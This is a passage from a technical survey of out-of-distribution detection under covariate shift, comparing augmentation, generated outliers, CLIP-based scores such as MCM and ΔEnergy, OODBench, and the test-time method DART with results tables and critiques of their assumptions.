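| PixMix | 57.27% | 65.02 / 77.03 | 61.07 / 70.00 | 62.51 / 73.47 |

AugMix raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66% and also improved accuracy, so detection and generalisation do not have to conflict. But SHE's far-OOD AUROC barely changed with AugMix and fell with the other augmentations. GradNorm did worse on far-OOD images with all six methods. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

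The weighted-average formula shows how much of SHE's improvement comes from csID images. With ordinary training, their estimated AUROC against near-OOD images was 49.9%, no better than chance. If AugMix left SHE's result on clean images unchanged, the csID figure must have risen to about 66%. Even if the clean result rose to 82.16%, the best near-OOD figure that Zhang and colleagues found in the standard test, the csID figure would still be about 58%. SHE therefore became better at accepting altered images as well as at ranking clean ones. With MSP, the csID estimate rises only from 47.1% to 50.2%.

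Augmentation doesn't require images of unknown classes or images from the place of use, so it is easier to apply than SCONE or DUL. However, the results come from one training run per method, and accuracy on csID images is still only about 39% with AugMix, up from about 35%.

### Generated outliers

Training on real outliers helps mainly when they resemble the unknown images in the test. In the standard test on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure with TIN-597 reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 81.05% for the best post-hoc method. TIN-597 resembles Tiny-ImageNet, one of the near-OOD datasets. On far-OOD images, outlier exposure reached 81.41%, lower than several methods that use no outliers.

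Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make outliers from the training images instead. Their method, SONA, adds noise to an image, then uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove the noise while steering the result towards a new class. A photograph of a barn can become one of an airliner in similar surroundings.

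SONA decides what to change by comparing the noise that the model predicts with and without the original label. The regions where the two predictions differ most probably show the labelled object, so SONA steers them away from the old label and towards the new one. It preserves the original content where the predictions differ least. The classifier then learns to make uncertain predictions for the altered image, and an additional loss reduces the information shared between the features of the altered and original images.

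On ImageNet-200, SONA reached AUROCs of 88.38% on near-OOD and 95.87% on far-OOD images in the standard test. Outlier exposure with real images from the other 800 ImageNet classes reached 84.84% and 89.02%. SONA's clean accuracy was 86.64%, about the same as with ordinary training. Without the step that preserves the background, its near-OOD AUROC fell to 84.56%. The detector seems to benefit from outliers that are hard to distinguish from in-distribution images by appearance.

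Yoon and colleagues say SONA needs no additional dataset, but it uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge collection of web images that may well include the unknown classes. They report that SONA's advantage extends to full-spectrum tests, although its training examples cover only half of what such a test requires. The examples show new objects in familiar surroundings, but not familiar objects with a new appearance. A generator could in principle supply these too, for example by changing the style of an image of a barn while keeping the barn, and the classifier could then train on the new image with the label "barn".

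## Vision-language models and streams of shifted data

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that SONA uses, learned from captioned images on the web. Classifiers can learn from such data too. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training brought the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.

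### Classifying and refusing with CLIP

To classify dogs and cars with CLIP, a developer only has to write a label for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The system scales all vectors to length one and compares the image's vector $z_I(x)$ with the vector $z_T(t_k)$ of each label:

$$s_k(x) = z_I(x) \cdot z_T(t_k)$$

This number, the cosine similarity, is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. The system predicts the label with the highest similarity. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images of dogs or cars.

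The standard detector score for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$\mathrm{MCM}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

MCM is MSP with similarities in place of logits. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the score is to small differences in similarity. With two classes, a blurred dog that has a similarity of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.20 to "car" gets an MCM score of 0.98 at $\tau = 0.01$ but only 0.51 at $\tau = 1$. With more than two classes, the temperature can also change the order in which images rank, so results from two papers with different temperatures are results for different detectors.

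A wolf is an unknown class here because "wolf" is not on the list of labels, although CLIP has almost certainly been trained on captioned pictures of wolves. Some detectors use this training. NegLabel, for example, adds many other names to the list and treats a good match with one of them as a sign that the image belongs to an unknown class.

### What counts as a shift for CLIP

A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on photographs, but probably not to CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs are common. Outsiders cannot check this because CLIP's training images are not public. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for classes in *OODBench*. They argue that researchers cannot define unknown inputs by the categories missing from the training data when a model has learned an open-ended range of concepts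 from data they often cannot inspect.

In practice, researchers count an image as csID if it differs from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For CLIP, the term therefore reflects the design of the test more than the data the model was trained on. The term is closer to its usual meaning when developers fine-tune CLIP on a few ordinary photographs of each class, because a sketch then differs from the model's most recent training images.

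In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran early tests of such models in OpenOOD v1.5, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels or captions. Most newer methods build on CLIP.

### ImageNet-FS-X

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested whether wide exposure to web images is enough to make a CLIP-based detector largely insensitive to changes in known images. It used WordNet to sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 558 groups of closely related classes, then divided the groups to get 500 known and 500 unknown classes. For instance, Dalmatians are known, while Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog, are unknown.

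ImageNet-X contains 25,000 ordinary photographs of known classes and 25,000 of unknown ones. ImageNet-FS-X adds 25,135 altered images of the known classes and 24,865 of the unknown classes, all from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Known and unknown images come from the same sources, so a detector can't use differences between datasets to tell them apart. The published image counts add up, but the class counts must contain a mistake, because they list nearly 1,000 classes for ImageNet-R, which has only 200.

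The table gives AUROC for six of the nine detectors tested.

| Detector | What it adds to plain CLIP | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 74.32% | 68.83% | 5.5 |
| GL-MCM | Matches between labels and parts of the image | 75.36% | 70.79% | 4.6 |
| NegLabel | Names of other things | 72.15% | 68.50% | 3.7 |
| CLIPN-A | A second text network for "no" labels | 77.08% | 69.81% | 7.3 |
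| CoOp | Label wording learned from 16 images per class | 76.63% | 69.41% | 7.2 |
| NegPrompt | Learned wording for unknown classes | 80.95% | 75.14% | 5.8 |

All nine detectors did worse with altered images, so pre-training on the web does not remove the problem. The drops look small beside those of 10 to 20 points in the OpenOOD tests, but the two are not comparable, because ImageNet-FS-X also alters the unknown images. Consider a score that ranks every ordinary image above every altered one and otherwise guesses. Its AUROC for each pair of groups would be:

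| | Ordinary unknown images | Altered unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary known images | 50% | 100% |
| Altered known images | 0% | 50% |

The four comparisons have almost equal weight in ImageNet-FS-X, so this useless score would have a pooled AUROC of 50%. If all the unknown images were ordinary, its AUROC would be only 25%. Sensitivity to appearance therefore helps a detector in one comparison and hurts it in another, and the pooled AUROC hides much of the harm.

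The benchmark's creators conclude that methods trained on a few images of each class lose more performance than zero-shot methods, but the evidence is thin. The four trained methods dropped by an average of 5.9 points and the five zero-shot methods by 5.3, and CLIPN-A, which the creators count as zero-shot, had the largest drop.

They also built Wilds-FS-X from two practical collections. The covariate shift is a new camera location in the wildlife camera photographs and a different year in the satellite images of buildings and land use. On the satellite images, all nine detectors had AUROCs between 51% and 57%, close to chance. On the wildlife photographs, NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-FS-X, came last with 57.62%, while MCM reached 76.42%.

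Zero-shot CLIP labelled only 7.63% of the known animals correctly at the original locations and 14.68% at the new ones, so MCM's result does not mean that CLIP recognised the animals. The unknown group also includes photographs without any animal, and detecting these empty scenes may account for part of the AUROC. The higher accuracy at new locations shows that the distinction between original and shifted data can have little meaning for a zero-shot model, since it was not trained on images from any of the cameras.

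### Likelihood-aware semantic alignment

In 2023, Lu and colleagues proposed likelihood-aware semantic alignment (LSA), a way of fine-tuning CLIP for the full-spectrum test. They had found that plain CLIP still gave csID and unknown images heavily overlapping scores, but that images near the centre of their class had similar features whether or not their appearance had changed. LSA therefore tries to tie each label to the most typical features of its class.

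For each known class, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to CLIP's image features and draws random feature vectors from it. It keeps the vector with the highest probability density as a typical example of the class and the one with the lowest density as a stand-in for unknown images. It then learns vectors that are placed before the class name in each label, along with several "negative" labels that have no class name. Training matches the typical vectors to the class labels and the low-density ones to the negative labels, and pushes the negative labels away from the typical vectors.

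The stand-ins are a weak point because an improbable vector from the dog distribution could just as well represent an unusual picture of a dog. Training on them may therefore teach the model to reject some images that a full-spectrum system should accept.

The detector score compares an image's match with the $C$ known labels to its match with the $M$ negative ones:

$$D(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{s_k^{id}(x)} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s_k^{ood}(x)}$$

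Without a small temperature, these exponentials are similar in size. If an image's similarity to one of 1,000 labels rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.2, the first logarithm increases by only about 0.0001. The score is therefore close to a difference between two averages, and a good match with a single class hardly affects it. This may be why Lu and colleagues add another score for near-OOD images, the highest similarity to any known label. If they use it only for those images, their procedure needs information that a deployed system lacks, because nobody can sort unknown images into near-OOD and far-OOD before detecting them.

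They report near-OOD gains of 15.26% and 18.88% over existing methods on the two OpenOOD full-spectrum benchmarks. Gains that large would be hard to get from tuning alone, but the extra score makes it unclear how much of the improvement would remain in practice.

### ΔEnergy

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, address detection and generalisation together. Their score, ΔEnergy, measures how much an image's energy changes when one erases its best match. In the simplest version, the method computes the energy from all the similarities, sets the highest one to zero and computes the energy again. If $s_1$ is the highest similarity, the difference is

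$$\Delta E(x) = \log \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau} - \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big)$$

The change is large if one label matches much better than all the others. Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that known images score higher than unknown ones, but as stated it assumes only that the known image has the higher top similarity, which is not sufficient. Suppose a known image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.25 to two labels, and an unknown one has 0.24 and 0.14. At their temperature of 0.01, the known image scores about 0.7 and the unknown one about 10.

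The formula is also closer to MCM than it looks. At $\tau = 0.01$, a similarity of 0.2 contributes $e^{20}$ to the sum, so the 1 in the second logarithm is negligible. What remains is

$$\Delta E(x) \approx -\log(1 - p_1)$$

where $p_1$ is the MCM score at the same temperature. This rises whenever $p_1$ does, so the two scores rank images almost identically. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues erase each of the two best matches in turn and average the results, which gives approximately

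$$\Delta E(x) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1-p_1) + \log(1-p_2)\big]$$

Because of the second term, ΔEnergy penalises an image less if the doubt is between two known classes than if it is spread over more. An image with probabilities of 60% and 30% for two dog breeds scores 0.64 or slightly more, while one with 60% for one breed and 10% for each of four others scores 0.51.

To test the score, they treated a random 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as unknown. The altered known images came from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives AUROC against the unknown classes.

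| Score | Ordinary known images | Altered known images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.94% | 67.21% |
| MCM | 85.81% | 75.66% |
| MSP | 85.64% | 78.64% |
| ΔEnergy | 87.10% | 78.68% |

On altered images, ΔEnergy and MSP performed almost equally, as the approximation suggests if MSP uses a similar temperature. ODIN had a lower FPR95 than ΔEnergy on these images, 61.25% against 67.16%.

To improve generalisation, the method fine-tunes the label wording on 16 images per class. It multiplies the image's vector, element by element, by the vector of the best-matching label. It then keeps the 40% to 60% of elements that contribute most to the match and sets the others to zero. In addition to the usual classification loss, training penalises any rise in energy that this masking causes. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model that behaves similarly on full and masked features should also behave similarly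 on ordinary and altered images. Their proof requires the masked vector to stay close to the full one, which is a strong assumption when the method removes about half the elements.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, altered | AUROC, altered known against unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.11% | 61.36% | 72.94% |
| CRoFT | 82.03% | 62.83% | 76.30% |
| GalLoP | 84.51% | 61.75% | 56.97% |
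| ΔEnergy fine-tuning | 81.52% | 63.28% | 81.90% |

CRoFT and GalLoP also aim to improve both abilities. The new method has the best accuracy on altered images, but it leads CRoFT by less than half a point, and it is three points less accurate than GalLoP on ordinary images. Its main strength is detection, where part of its lead comes from its score, ΔEnergy, which reached 78.68% without any fine-tuning. The other methods in the table use MCM or GL-MCM.

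### Comparing images part by part

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a training-free method that looks for familiar parts instead of judging an image as a whole. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. For a new image, CoOD uses CLIP to locate each part, blurs everything else and measures how well the part matches its name. The first component of the score is the average match over the parts, multiplied by the probability of the class.

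The second component checks how the parts are arranged. CoOD compares up to four patches from each part with patches in a small store of training images, and looks for a simple geometric transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale, that aligns the two sets. A cup with its handle inside the bowl has the right parts but doesn't fit any stored cup well. Both checks seem suited to full-spectrum detection, since a drawn dog still has a head, ears and legs in the usual places.

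In one test, all the known images were altered pictures of 314 ImageNet classes, and all the unknown ones were ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes. Plain scores did poorly:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 59.4% | 87.8% |
| ΔEnergy | 63.6% | 84.9% |
| MCM | 66.3% | 80.0% |
| CoOD, fast version | 68.3% | 80.2% |
| CoOD | 79.6% | 58.1% |

CoOD leads by a wide margin in this test, which isolates the comparison that pooled full-spectrum scores obscure. ΔEnergy falls behind MCM, although it was ahead in the similar test by Zhu and colleagues. The two tests divide the classes differently, and different temperatures may also have contributed to the reversal.

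Liu and colleagues suggest that CoOD succeeds because arrangement depends less on appearance than other features do, but they do not report separate results for the two components on this test. CoOD also scored lower than ODIN, 93.6% against 95.1%, when the known images came from ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, and the unknown images came from four easier datasets.

One way they choose the weight between the two components is to treat rotated and blurred training images as examples of unknown inputs. This could favour a weight that makes the system reject blurred images of known classes, which a full-spectrum system should accept.

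CoOD is also slow. On the same computer, MCM processes 89 images per second and CoOD about 1.5. The fast version reaches 85 by skipping the search for parts in the image, but it loses most of the improvement in the test above.

### Large models that answer questions

Large vision-language models such as GPT-4o take an image and a question and reply in text, so they don't need a fixed list of classes. OODBench tests how well they recognise common objects in difficult conditions. Lin and colleagues took pictures from two collections of everyday scenes and two of street scenes. They selected objects that CLIP or BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text, associated only weakly with the picture, and put those that both models failed on in a hard group. The benchmark has about 40,000 image-object pairs, of which 18,000 are in the hard group.

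For each pair, the researchers asked whether the image contained the object and, separately, whether it did not. Most of the ten models were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard group than on ordinary pairs. Several erred mainly by overlooking objects, which in a car could mean missing a pedestrian. These models found about 90% of the objects in ordinary pairs, but LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL found fewer than half of those in the hard group. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard group by about 10% for Gemini and two InternVL models.

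These results only partly reflect covariate shift. The hard group includes objects with an unusual shape or appearance, but also ordinary objects that are a minor part of the scene, such as a small car in the background. The selection method guarantees some of the drop, because the researchers kept objects that two related models had already failed to match. The ten models belong to the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, and newer ones may do considerably better. OODBench also requires an answer to every question, so it doesn't measure whether a model would decline to answer when it can't see the object clearly.

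### When unknown classes change too

If a roadside camera has to classify dogs and cars, fog will alter its pictures of wolves as well as those of dogs and cars. A foggy picture of a wolf is an example of covariate-shifted OOD (csOOD), an image of an unknown class that has undergone the same change of appearance as the csID images.

The standard ImageNet full-spectrum benchmarks contain no csOOD images of this kind. Their csID images include cartoons and noisy photographs, while their unknown images are ordinary photographs and textures. A detector can therefore use the look of an image as evidence of its class. Suppose it recognises renditions and corrupted images perfectly, always accepts them and uses MSP for everything else. These images make up 40,000 of the 95,000 known ones. If MSP has an AUROC of 76% on the other 55,000, the detector's near-OOD AUROC is

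$$\frac{55{,}000 \times 0.76 + 40{,}000 \times 1}{95{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

MSP alone reaches 60.79%, so the new detector would look like a major improvement, yet it would accept every cartoon of a wolf. Nobody has proposed such a detector, but a method trained or tuned on altered known images and ordinary unknown ones could learn the same rule without its developers noticing.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, from March 2026, tests the foggy-morning case by applying the same severe corruption to known and unknown images. With ImageNet as the known data and five unknown datasets, MSP's average AUROC fell from 86.94% on clean images to 72.81%. ViM and the Mahalanobis score, which both rely on statistics of the clean training images, fell further, from 87.60% to 30.28% and from 80.57% to 26.25% respectively. Under corruption, these two methods usually ranked unknown images as more familiar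 than known ones.

An AUROC so far below chance means that the corrupted known and unknown images remain distinguishable, but the detector's scores tend to rank them in the opposite order from the one it learned on clean data.

### Tracking the separation with two prototypes

The paper's method, DART, tries to find that direction again in each new batch of images. It needs neither labels nor training data, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. DART keeps two prototypes, one for known and one for unknown images. Each is an average feature vector, and the line between them gives the direction that separates the groups. The method works as follows:

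1. For the first batch, DART computes the MSP of every image. Otsu's method, a standard way of splitting a set of numbers in two, finds the threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible. The images above it count provisionally as known and those below it as unknown.
2. DART averages the features of each group to get the two prototypes. It does this separately in several layers of the network.
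3. For each image in the next batch, it measures the distance $d_I$ to the known prototype and $d_O$ to the unknown one, and computes
$$\mathrm{RDS}(x) = 1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$
An image at distances of 3 and 7 scores 0.7, so a higher score means that it is closer to the known prototype.
4. Otsu's method splits the batch again, this time by these scores. DART discards images unusually far from their prototype and averages the rest of each group.
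5. Each new prototype is 80% the old one and 20% the new average.
6. The detector score is the average of an image's RDS over the layers.

The update in step 5 determines how quickly DART adapts. If fog arrives suddenly, about half of each prototype reflects the new conditions after three batches. Using several layers helps because different corruptions affect the layers differently. In one example, noise did the most damage in the later layers and blur in the earlier ones.

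The known and unknown prototypes can also end up swapped, and every later batch would then reinforce the error. Every tenth batch, DART therefore compares both prototypes with the average of the images that MSP would classify as known. It swaps them if the known prototype is more than twice as far from that average as the unknown one and is also less similar to it in direction.

The table compares DART's AUROC with the best AUROC among the other methods in each test. "Corrupted" means the same corruption affects both known and unknown images.

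| Known data and network | Best other method, corrupted | DART, corrupted | DART, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, convolutional network | 80.01% (ODIN) | 89.05% | 96.13% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 84.18% (LoCoOp) | 96.30% | 99.65% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 83.56% (OODD) | 77.69% | 89.78% |

With CLIP, MCM fell from 96.39% on clean images to 81.43% on corrupted ones. DART did about as well under severe corruption as MCM did on clean images. On CIFAR-100, OODD had a higher AUROC than DART. Like DART, OODD adapts during use, but it needs features from the training set and more memory.

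The ImageNet average hides large differences between datasets. DART reached 99.43% on textures and about 93% on scenes and plants, but only 66.63% on ImageNet-O, where OODD reached 65.83%. Most of the unknown datasets look quite unlike ImageNet, and each of these tests used only one, so splitting a batch into two groups partly means separating two datasets. DART still worked with two unknown datasets in the same stream, but its AUROC fell to 68.08% with all five, presumably because a single prototype cannot represent such a varied group.

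### What the batches have to contain

In the main tests, every batch held 100 known and 100 unknown images, a larger share of unknown images than most real systems would receive. With iNaturalist plants as the unknown data, DART's AUROC fell from 93.88% when 80% of the images were known to 70.31% when 90% were. Otsu's method always makes two groups, so if a batch contains only known images, it will still put some of them in the unknown group.

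A partial remedy is to begin the stream with five balanced batches and then update the prototypes more slowly. With these changes, DART's AUROC was still 89.20% when 99% of the images belonged to known classes. But the balanced batches require collecting about 500 images of unknown classes and knowing that they are unknown. DART can also process images one at a time after a balanced start. With 20 starting images, it reached 93.68% on iNaturalist but only 68.68% on scenes from Places, compared with 96.31% for full batches.

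The method can also fail when the shift is more severe in the known images than in the unknown ones, or the reverse. It performed well when several corruptions occurred in the same batch, and its AUROC stayed above 90% even when the known and unknown images had different types of corruption. But when the known images had the most severe corruption and the unknown ones the mildest, AUROC was 0.29%, because DART separated the groups almost perfectly but labeled them the wrong way round. The developers suspect that the badly corrupted known images had a lower MSP than the unknown ones, so the check for reversed prototypes failed as well.

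With the severities reversed, AUROC was 100%. That result is no more reassuring, because DART could have achieved it by separating badly corrupted images from mildly corrupted ones, regardless of class. The developers consider such unequal shifts unlikely when all the images come from the same camera at the same time, and they limit their claims to shared shifts. A hospital that pools scans from an old and a new machine could not rely on that assumption if most of the scans showing unfamiliar diseases came from one machine.
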